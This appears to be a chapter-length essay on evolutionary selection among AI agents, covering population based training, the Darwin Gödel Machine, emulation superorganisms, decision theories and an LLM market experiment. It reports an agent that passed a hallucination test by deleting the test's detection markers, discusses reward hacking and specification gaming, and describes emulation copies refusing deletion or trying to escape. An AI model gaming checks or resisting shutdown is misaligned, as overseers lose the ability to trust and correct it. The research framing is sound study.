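Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) added copying to parallel training in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Their method trains a population of networks in parallel, each with its own starting weights and settings, and compares their scores at intervals. In one version, a network in the bottom 20 percent replaces its weights and settings with those of a randomly chosen network in the top 20 percent. The method then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues until the next comparison.

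If a population of 40 goes through this together, eight networks copy the weights of others. Networks in the top group have an average fitness of 2, those in the bottom group have a fitness of 0, and the rest have a fitness of 1. The resource being reallocated is the computing power that had been training the weak networks, which now trains copies of the strong ones. This is automated breeding, since researchers choose the score and write the copying rule.

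The main experiment used DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional tasks such as finding a goal in a maze. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 40 agents on each of 15 levels. For comparison, they also trained 40 agents that had random settings and never copied one another. Averaged over the levels, the best agent reached 93 percent of human performance without copying and 106 percent with it. Copying raised the score on twelve levels and lowered it slightly on two.

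The method also changes the settings during training. On one of the levels, the learning rate gradually fell, as it does in many hand-designed schedules. Keeping the final settings fixed for a whole run worked less well, so the advantage didn't come only from finding one good combination.

### Inheriting what the winner learned

A network's weights, unlike a bacterium's genes, contain everything it has learned so far, so a copy starts with the winner's acquired skill. This inherited training belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

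For example, suppose five networks score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. In each round, the weakest network loads the weights of the strongest, and then training raises all five scores by 5 points.

| Round | Average at start | After copying | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| 2 | 43 | 49 | 54 |
| 3 | 54 | 58 | 63 |
| 4 | 63 | 65 | 70 |

Copying adds 8 points, then 6, 4 and 2. After that it adds nothing, because all five networks descend from the one that started at 50 and have the same score. Training still adds 5 points per round. In the real method, changes to the settings create new differences for selection to act on.

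Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying the weights and copying the settings separately on four levels, with 20 agents each. On a maze level, agents that never copied scored 82.2. Copying only the settings gave 81.5, copying only the weights gave 74.2, and copying both gave 96.1. Copying both beat no copying on all four levels, but on one level copying only the weights scored slightly higher than copying both.

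### Losing diversity too early

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two experiments, and in both, every final network descended from a single founder. Small populations lose their variety sooner. On the Atari game Amidar, copying lowered the best agent's average score from 1,742 to 1,511 in populations of 10, but raised it from 2,055 to 3,018 in populations of 80.

The method also favors short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score quickly but slows its later progress. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), the 2017 method therefore produces worse networks than good hand-designed schedules, which often keep the rate high for much of the training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) connects this bias to how often selection takes place. Frequent comparisons leave a slowly improving network little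 time to catch up.

In 2019, researchers reported using population based training for agents that reached human-level play in the video game Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft II. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that the method has rarely been used to train language models after pretraining. They adapted it for models that learn from tasks with automatically checked answers.

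Their version replaces models less readily, because test scores are noisy and frequent replacement reduces diversity. It considers changing only models in the bottom quarter. A model moderately far behind the best keeps its weights and gets new settings, and only one very far behind loads another model's weights. Those weights can come from a current top performer or from one of up to ten saved earlier versions that scored at least as well as the current best. It also compares models after equal amounts of running time, so a model can't get ahead just by training longer.

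Xu and colleagues compared a population of eight models trained this way with eight models trained independently, using the same computing resources. The population had the higher average score on all four sets of tasks, which covered reasoning and the use of software tools. When the researchers deliberately chose poor starting settings for one set of puzzles, the population kept improving, while the independent models lost their early gains.

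### How much inherited learning speeds up adaptation

Lo and Zhao compare selection with and without inherited learning in a mathematical model. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, and those that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. Like a Kelly bettor, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to each action's chance of success. Any other division reduces its growth by the relative entropy between the true chances and that division.

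In Lo and Zhao's main example, the first action's chance of success changes permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right division, and everyone else still follows the old one. Lo and Zhao consider three ways of adapting. In the Darwinian case, behaviour is fixed and only the lineages' shares change. In the Lamarckian case, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10 percent of its remaining gap to the right division in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement. In the agent-directed case, the badly adapted lineage first generates one or more variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

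| Generations until the loss falls to | 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Once it is common, the loss shrinks at a long-run rate of 2D per generation, where D is that lineage's initial growth advantage, here 0.081. In the Lamarckian case the rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes. Lamarckian adaptation is therefore faster in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−D), or 7.8 percent in this example.

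If learning is slower than that, inheriting it makes long-run improvement slower than under selection alone. The learners improve enough to avoid being replaced, but they approach the best behaviour more slowly than selection would have spread it. This slowdown takes a long time to matter when the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. With λ at 5 percent, learning would still cut the loss to 1 percent in about 45 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone.

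Search always raises the rate further, but with diminishing returns. When a variant can close at most half the gap, generating more variants cannot close more than half before learning begins. The table also counts generations without accounting for the computing power they use. If each variant uses computing power, an agent that wants to adapt with as little of it as possible should generate fewer variants on harder problems, where each one achieves less.

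The ranking assumes that learning and search aim at the right target. If they don't, the population recovers only because the well-adapted lineage keeps its behaviour and eventually outgrows the learning one. In the example, if the target were 50 percent instead of 60, this recovery would happen at about a quarter of the Darwinian rate. A procedure that scored both lineages by the wrong target and overwrote the lower scorer could remove the well-adapted lineage, which the population needs to recover.

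### A system that keeps its failures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that keeps low-scoring members as long as they still work. Its members are language model agents that write software. They all use the same fixed language models, but they inherit and change the code around the models, such as their tools and the order in which they work. A separate model studies an agent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the agent then rewrites its own code to make it. The system tests each new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It discards the rest, which were about half of the new agents in one experiment.

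Any agent in the archive with a less than perfect score can become a parent again. Its chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of test problems it solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 20 percent and has none gets 0.047, so the system picks it almost half as often.

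Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. They also tested a version that always chose the best agent in the archive as the parent and one with no archive, which kept only the latest working agent.

| Share of problems solved | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
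|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, any agent can be a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the improvement. But this comparison exaggerates the value of keeping poor agents, because the version without an archive also lost good ones whenever a new agent was worse than its parent. The version that always builds on the best agent is closer to a procedure that erases failures, and it scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so always building on the highest scorer would have ended that line of descent.

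A run of the full system on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive, so some of the difference in results may reflect the extra spending.

SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws make the 50 percent figure hard to interpret. They affect the comparison between versions less, because the versions were tested on the same benchmark and rank in the same order on Polyglot.

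*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by measuring whole clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a low score can still count as valuable if its descendants do well.

Keeping the saved file of a weak training run takes few resources compared with continuing the run. Stopping the run frees its processors, and deleting the file afterwards frees only storage, so most of the benefit of moving computing power to better candidates is available without erasing anything. Lenski's laboratory similarly discards most of each culture but keeps frozen samples that it can revive.

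Immediately erasing weak agents prevents a run from returning to a slow starter or building on a poor agent with a useful feature. It also makes scoring mistakes harder to undo. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers the test used to detect them. Under a rule that overwrites low scorers with high ones, that agent's code could have replaced that of agents that had left the markers in place. With the archive, Zhang and colleagues can trace such a change to the agent that introduced it and go back to an earlier version.

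## Copies that share one goal and give up their resources willingly

A weak network can't resist when population based training overwrites it, but animals and people usually try to keep their resources. Sometimes, though, a copy gives up its resources willingly. Selection can favour this if the resources go to other copies that have inherited the same willingness.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition in 1964. Helping spreads if

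r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring that helping costs the helper, b is the number it adds for the recipient, and r is their relatedness. The reason, as Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, is that a relative may carry the same genes for helping and pass them on. Relatedness measures how much likelier a helper's partner is to be a helper than a non-helper's partner is. It is one half for full siblings, and 1 if every copy deals only with exact copies of itself.

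Suppose a copy in a poor location would return 0.5 from its unit of resources, while a copy in a good location would return 1.5 from the same unit. If the first gives its unit to the second, the giver loses 0.5 (c) and the recipient gains 1.5 (b), so giving spreads if relatedness (r) is above one third. Selection then favours giving between full siblings (r = 1/2) but not between cousins (r = 1/8). Between identical copies (r = 1), it favours giving whenever the recipient would get a higher return from the unit than the giver would.

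Experiments with simulated robots support Hamilton's rule. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* that altruism in groups of foraging robots depended on relatedness and on how much helping lowered the helper's fitness and raised the recipient's. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes populations of 100 robots that evolved for 500 generations. Robots whose partners were clones evolved to help often. Those with unrelated partners actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than chance would predict.

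Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports views ranging from "almost never holds" to the claim that the underlying theory is as general as natural selection. Biologists agree that the rule works when costs and benefits simply add up. If two helpers together achieve more than twice what one does, the rule needs extra terms, which van Veelen supplies. A common statistical version fits any data, but Allen points out that it requires knowing the outcome beforehand and so predicts nothing new.

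### The body and cancer

An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry almost the same genes. According to *Cancer*, a review that applies ecology to the disease, body cells give up their own reproduction to help spread their shared genetic material. Damaged or surplus cells dismantle themselves, which leaves space and nutrients for their neighbours. Cells succeed if the whole animal reproduces, so a skin cell that dies on time does more for its genes, through the animal's eggs or sperm, than one that keeps dividing.

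Mutations can break this arrangement. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation. Cancer cells multiply without restraint, don't die when they should, stop doing their share of the work, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings. They outgrow their neighbours, although their lineage usually dies with the body. *Principles of cooperation across systems* adds that cells in advanced cancers may start to cooperate again, for the benefit of the tumour.

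### Selection within and between groups

Suppose two groups each contain 100 copies, some of them givers and the rest refusers. A refuser leaves one copy plus a bonus equal to the share of givers in its group. A giver gets the same bonus but leaves 0.2 fewer copies, because giving uses up some of its resources.

| | Givers and refusers at start | After one round | Givers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
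| Group 1 | 90 and 10 | 153 and 19 | 90% → 89.0% |
| Group 2 | 10 and 90 | 9 and 99 | 10% → 8.3% |
| Both groups | 100 and 100 | 162 and 118 | 50% → 57.9% |

Givers lost share in both groups but gained share overall, because the group with more givers grew faster. This gain also follows from Hamilton's rule. The average giver is in a group with 82 percent givers and the average refuser is in one with 18 percent, so r is the difference, 0.64. Each giver gives up 0.2 of a copy and adds one copy to its group in total, and 0.64 × 1 is more than 0.2. If both groups had started with half givers, r would have been zero and the givers' overall share would have dropped to 46.4 percent.

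The givers' gain is also temporary if the groups stay separate. Their overall share peaks at about 78 percent after six rounds and falls back to half after 18. By then nearly all copies belong to the first group, where refusers have been gaining the whole time.

Founding every new group from a single copy prevents this, because each group then starts with only givers or only refusers. A group of givers multiplies by 1.8 per round, while a group of refusers stays the same size. Similarly, each new animal grows from one cell, so a cancerous mutation in the parent's liver doesn't reach the offspring.

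### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) extended this reasoning to hypothetical software minds. A whole brain emulation would be a program that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Copies would start with everything the person knew, then diverge through experience or deliberate changes. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

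Accepting deletion would make such a group more productive. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, so a superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, run a copy for a short task, then delete that copy and give its computing power to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

He expects even larger gains from experiments. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software, most of which would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The procedure resembles population-based training, except that the copies would understand what was happening and might try to escape if they cared mainly about themselves.

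Under competition, these advantages would make superorganisms more numerous. If emulations are cheap to copy, their owners will keep making more until wages barely cover the rent on a computer. Suppose the rent is $1.00 an hour and a self-concerned emulation earns just that. A superorganism whose members each earn $1.10 an hour can bid the rent up to $1.05 and still make a profit, but the self-concerned emulation can no longer afford to run. Strategy B in the ledger also disappeared despite breaking even.

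Shulman allows that members might have different reasons to accept deletion. Some people might see it as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before carries on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies.

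A country could ban such practices, but Shulman doubts the ban would last if rival countries grew faster without one. He also imagines a war in which striking first wins but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism might attack because it could soon replace the members it lost. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some global authority controlled the competition. The abstract of his talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) applies the argument to intelligent programs in general.

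### Hanson's clans and short-lived copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) also describes a world of cheap emulations, or ems, most of them temporary. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Spurs do much of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a workday, and they end or retire before the day is over. Retired spurs can run very slowly, which costs little. Ems regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

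Hanson and Shulman agree that competition would produce large numbers of short-lived copies, but disagree about what would make those copies cooperate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade would cheaply achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, without being devoted to the farmers who replaced them. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer afford to live. Hanson expects some selection for ems that accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

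A spur might still break its agreement when the day ends, so someone would have to enforce it. Hanson answers that ems would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same system within a clan would add little cost.

He also doubts that shared values would extend far. They are usually stronger in a team or firm than in a nation, and keeping them uniform across a large system may take a lot of resources. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that industrial economies had to weaken family clans, because strong clans favoured their own members and kept people from moving to jobs that suited them. He expects em firms and cities to guard against clans for the same reason. Shulman's clans would therefore have to be productive enough to make up for their lost flexibility.

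Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks Hanson underestimates selection. Writing for Econlib (2016), he asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. Hanson's workers would then behave more like Shulman's, though they would be devoted to an employer rather than to a group of copies.

### Divergence, refusal and shared errors

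Copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and their aims may drift apart. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from the same saved state, but this also deletes whatever the copy has learned. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up chances to learn from their tasks. It may also be hard to combine in one mind what different specialists have learned. Shulman would save a new state after useful learning, but that state could also contain changed values and would need testing again. Frequent resets therefore suit short, repetitive tasks better than work that depends on experience.

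A copy that starts refusing deletion is like a cancer cell. It keeps its computing power, and if it can copy itself, it can spread among copies that still comply, as the refusers did in the first group. Resets prevent this because new copies come from the saved state and not from the refuser, much as each new body starts from a single cell. Resets fail if the refuser gains control of the copying or if the saved state has the flaw.

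Identical copies also make identical errors, so replacing a failed copy with a fresh one repeats the mistake, and copies that check each other's work may all miss it. Shulman proposes exhaustive testing, but no set of tests covers every situation. A group could keep several different templates, but their values might differ too. Hanson expects em teams to combine varied sources of information and styles of thinking, which limits how many of a team's members can be copies of one person.

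### Decision theories competing in a population

Copies may also cooperate without a shared goal. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma and each cares only about its own payoff. If they use the same procedure and have the same information, they will either both cooperate or both defect. A copy that follows causal decision theory will defect, because it compares its actions while holding the other player's action fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which a copy considers what would happen if the procedure itself gave a different answer, and therefore cooperates with the other copy.

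Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested whether agents that reason this way spread. In each generation, agents played 100 rounds and added up their payoffs. The program then copied 1 percent of the agents, favouring high earners, and used the copies to replace 1 percent, favouring low earners. It also gave 0.1 percent a randomly chosen type. This resembles the Moran process, except that success also affects which agents are replaced.

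The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents got 7 if they cooperated and 4 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defected, as causal decision theory recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third used FDT. Before each game, agents saw a signal of their partner's type that was right 90 percent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

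FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than the defectors. They needed it to be right about 65 percent of the time to win.

The FDT agents also eventually won when defectors initially outnumbered them about nine to one, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio did not change. Topper reports that FDT agents began to cooperate only when the two types were about equally common. Until then both types defected, so selection favoured neither. Mutation, which randomly changes agents' types and so makes unequal shares more equal, would have brought the FDT agents to that point.

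In the second game, an agent sees two open boxes. One always contains 1,000. The other contains 10,000 only if a predictor, which is right 99 percent of the time, expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind when both boxes are full. FDT agents would leave it, and they average 9,910. Causal agents would take both boxes, so they usually find the second one empty and average 1,100. FDT quickly took over with these values, but in only three of six runs with random rewards and accuracies. FDT does better whenever the predictor is accurate enough and the reward large enough, because agents that would leave the 1,000 behind usually find the second box full.

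In the third game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. A third of the agents guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that others of their type would guess as they did, and chose 21.05, which was exactly right. Causal agents left their own type out of the calculation and chose 23.68. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent causal agents. Topper concedes that this version of causal reasoning is "rather shallow". Causal decision theory allows an agent to learn from earlier rounds what others guess, which could have closed the gap.

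The prisoner's dilemma result depends more on the signal than on how the agents reason. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that relatedness in Hamilton's sense can come from "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a trait recognise one another without being kin. Topper's signal lets FDT agents recognise one another in the same way. With the basic payoffs, a program with no decision theory that simply cooperated with partners marked as its own type would have behaved just as they did.

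Topper also kept the signal's reliability constant, so no defector could evolve to imitate an FDT agent. A defector that sent the FDT signal 90 percent of the time would initially average 9.4 against FDT agents, which average only 6.7 against one another. It would spread until the signal became too unreliable for FDT agents to keep cooperating.

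## Language model agents that go bankrupt and are replaced

Topper programmed the rules that each type of agent followed. Language model agents can instead follow instructions in ordinary language, which a population can inherit and vary. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used such instructions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* to test how a market would affect a population of agents that knew nothing about how the market worked.

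Each population had twenty agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds, and the market adjusted their balances. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by modifying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version of the market ten times.

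Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was given the market's payment rule. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on their answers or earnings, so they couldn't work out what was profitable and adjust to it. The population could change only by replacing some prompts with altered copies of others. Copying passed on a prompt's wording, rewriting introduced variation, each bankruptcy freed one of the twenty places, and profit was the measure of success.

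### Two markets with different charges

Agents in the accuracy market paid a fine for a wrong answer but nothing for the tokens they used, while those in the token market paid for every token but not for wrong answers.

To illustrate the two rules with made-up amounts, suppose every agent starts with 20 units and earns 1 unit for each answer, right or wrong. It pays 2 units for each wrong answer in the accuracy market, or 0.004 units per token in the token market. At the start of the experiment, agents on average got 37 percent of their answers right and used 309 tokens per answer. After 100 answers, an agent with those averages has earned 100 units. In the accuracy market it has paid 126 units for 63 wrong answers, so its balance is 20 + 100 − 126 = −6. In the token market it has paid 123.6 units for 30,900 tokens, so its balance is −3.6 and it is bankrupt there too.

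| Balance after 100 answers | Accuracy market | Token market |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent: 37% correct, 309 tokens each | −6 | −3.6 |
| Careful agent: 94% correct, 500 tokens each | 108 | −80 |
| Brief agent: 10% correct, 160 tokens each | −60 | 56 |

Only the careful agent survives in the first market, and only the brief agent survives in the second. But the brief agent gains nothing from its mistakes, because an agent that used 160 tokens and got every answer right would also end up with 56 units in the token market. The payment rule alone therefore gives no reason for accuracy to fall.

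### Accuracy fell although nobody had priced it

In the accuracy market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent, and the final agents used many tokens. In the token market, average token use fell from 309 to 160, as expected given the charge, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Chance alone would produce so large a fall in accuracy about one time in fifty (p ≈ 0.02).

The agents inherited plain text, so Pilgrim and colleagues could read what had evolved. Prompts from the last rounds of the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". In the token market, the prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

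These instructions matter because a language model that writes out the steps of a long calculation can use earlier results in later steps. A model that is not allowed to show its working has to produce the final figure almost at once and is much more likely to get it wrong. In the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, so a straight line fitted to token use would account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. Because the two traits were correlated, like size and head start in the example of the four cells, selection for answers that used few tokens also selected for wrong ones.

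In the market, token use fell by 48 percent but the number of correct answers fell by 73 percent, so the agents used almost twice as many tokens per correct answer as they had at the start.

The token market also eliminated nearly all the original lineages. Of the twenty founding agents, an average of 1.3 still had descendants at the end, and the largest lineage made up 93 percent of the population. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. In the accuracy market, the largest lineage made up 47 percent of the population on average.

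Pilgrim and colleagues expect other traits to be linked in similar ways. They mention research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated situations, and other research in which training for human approval led to flattery at the expense of accuracy. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reported experiments in which optimising language models to win customers, voters or followers made them misaligned, meaning that they acted against what people wanted from them. The people who optimise such models gain from better sales pitches, while the harm from deceptive ones usually falls on the public.

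### The same experiment without selection

Rewriting could also have changed the agents' behaviour. A language model asked to alter a prompt for a mathematics assistant might tend to add advice about working carefully, whether or not that advice raises the agent's earnings. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a third, neutral version in which prompts were still rewritten, but the market priced neither accuracy nor tokens and success did not affect how many copies an agent left.

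Average accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38 to 67 percent, but the runs varied too much for the rise to be statistically significant. Drift is strong in a population of twenty, and agents in the same run share ancestors, so the 200 agents at the end amount to only ten independent results. Even so, rewriting could well have been biased towards accuracy by an amount too small for ten runs to detect reliably.

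In Price equation terms, the neutral runs have no selection term, so apart from drift they measure only the change during copying. If rewriting alone adds 29 percentage points, selection in the token market must have removed about 56 points to produce a net fall of 27. In the accuracy market, selection would account for about 28 of the 57 points gained. These figures are rough, since accuracy can't go above 100 percent or below zero and the two effects may not be additive.

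Selection therefore clearly caused the fall in accuracy in the token market, because any bias in the neutral runs was toward higher accuracy. The fall in token use can also be attributed to selection, since prompts that would make agents more accurate also tend to make them write more. In the accuracy market, selection probably contributed to the rise in accuracy, which was much larger than in the neutral runs, but rewriting could explain up to half of it. Rewriting may also have contributed to the high token use there, to the extent that it comes from prompts that ask for written working.

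The lineages also suggest selection in the token market. Drift would eventually leave a single lineage in any population, but an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived after 25 rounds in the neutral runs. The largest held 32 percent of the population, and no neutral run ended with a single lineage.

Other research shows how strong a bias in rewriting can be. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. They counted the different structures in each series of programs, ignoring details such as whether a command turned left or right. The median series had about 10, compared with an average of 143 when a conventional method replaced parts of the programs at random.

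The number of structures produced depended heavily on the wording of the request. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 structures on average, while asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Gurkan and colleagues could not easily predict which wordings would narrow the results, and similar requests sometimes had very different effects. Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted their rewriting instruction in a pilot, so a different instruction might have changed how much accuracy rose in the neutral runs.

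The bias may also depend on the text the model rewrites. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of language models and found that small biases could accumulate and shift properties such as length and difficulty towards particular values. A prompt that already requires silence might become more extreme when a model rewrites it, even if rewriting makes ordinary prompts more careful. In that case, selection would have started the fall in accuracy and rewriting would have added to it. Continuing the evolved populations for another 25 rounds without selection would test this. If accuracy recovered, rewriting must have counteracted the fall.

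### Brevity and accuracy in other tasks

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, chosen so that accuracy could rise or fall. In the pilot, agents solved about half the problems at the start. With easier problems, the agents might have written less without losing accuracy, because a model that can answer at once doesn't need to show its working.

Token limits also reduce accuracy in other settings. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied progressively tighter budgets to six models that had first run without a fixed limit. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Models that used fewer tokens when unrestricted generally lost less accuracy.

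Using more tokens does not make one model better than another, however. In a test of basic mathematics, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Phi-4 with a version of it that writes out long chains of reasoning:

| Model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 379 | 78.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, limited to 1,024 tokens | up to 1,024 | 53.5% |

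The reasoning version lost almost 19 points when it had to write less, yet the ordinary version was more accurate with far fewer tokens. The effect of charging agents for tokens therefore depends on how the agents differ. If they all run on the reasoning model and differ only in how briefly their prompts make them write, selection for lower token use would probably reduce accuracy. If some run on ordinary Phi-4, the same charge would favour them, and average accuracy on these problems would rise. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all used the same model, so their populations couldn't reduce token use by shifting to a different one.

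### Why this is not reward hacking

The result looks like reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This can happen because the scoring rule is flawed or because the agent finds a bug in its surroundings. A market that pays for silence and ignores mistakes would have a flawed scoring rule if its designers wanted correct answers.

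But no agent in the token market discovered the flaw. An agent with the prompt "You are a silent calculator" followed its instructions, just as an agent in the accuracy market did. It had that prompt because agents with wordier prompts had gone bankrupt. If the experimenters had moved it to the accuracy market, it would have kept answering briefly until it went bankrupt too. An agent that knew the payment rule and wanted to earn as much as possible would have started to show its working after the move.

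Reward hacking doesn't always require knowledge of the reward either. During reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, a model can develop a trick simply because the trick scored well. The model's own results change its weights, whereas in the token market each agent stayed the same throughout its life and only the make-up of the population changed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in their tasks after training, while people are using them, and notes that this behaviour may often originate in reward hacking during training.

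A search for signs of deception in the agents' reasoning would have found nothing, because no agent was trying to exploit the market. Checking the answers or comparing the prompts from the first and last rounds would have revealed the problem immediately. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that making each model behave well may not be enough to control a system of many agents. They compare the outcome to the selfish behaviour that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has predicted evolution would produce among AI systems, but point out that no agent in their experiment was pursuing its own interest.

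### Whether checking the answers would protect accuracy

Most real AI systems limit tokens or charge for them, so Pilgrim and colleagues expect some selection for brevity outside the laboratory. They also expect poor performance to hurt agents wherever someone checks the results, though in some fields nobody can check them or nobody does. Their experiment had no market that priced both accuracy and tokens, and they suggest one as a next step.

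In such a market, which agent comes out ahead can depend on how many mistakes are detected. Suppose the market applies both the fine of 2 and the token charge of 0.004 from the earlier made-up example. Over 100 answers, the brief agent uses 34,000 fewer tokens than the careful agent, which saves it 136 units. It also makes 84 more mistakes, which cost it 168 units if all are fined, so the careful agent comes out ahead. If the market detects only 70 percent of mistakes, the extra ones cost the brief agent only about 118 units, and it becomes more profitable. With these amounts, the market has to detect at least 81 percent of mistakes for the careful agent to come out ahead. A larger fine or a lower token charge would reduce that figure.

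### Choosing parents and adding trade

Pilgrim and colleagues also designed their program to pick parents from the five most profitable agents, which makes selection stronger than bankruptcy alone would. If eight agents go bankrupt in a round and the top five are equally likely to be the parent of each replacement, a top agent has an average fitness of 2.6, while the agent in sixth place has a fitness of 1, even if it earned almost as much. They compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm whose fitness function is economic, and argue that it captures what people do when they try several prompts, drop the ones that perform badly and copy the ones that perform well. Their experiment shows that this procedure can lower quality, but not how quickly or how often that happens in real businesses.

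Agents in the market didn't trade, negotiate or communicate with one another. This ruled out collusion but also removed a possible check on quality, because real customers might stop paying if they received wrong answers, much as bettors who forecast poorly lose money to those who forecast better.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a population of agents that trade. The agents all use the same fixed model but have different prompts. The system removes agents that go bankrupt. At each step of a task, the agents that judge themselves suited to it bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and receives any reward from that step.

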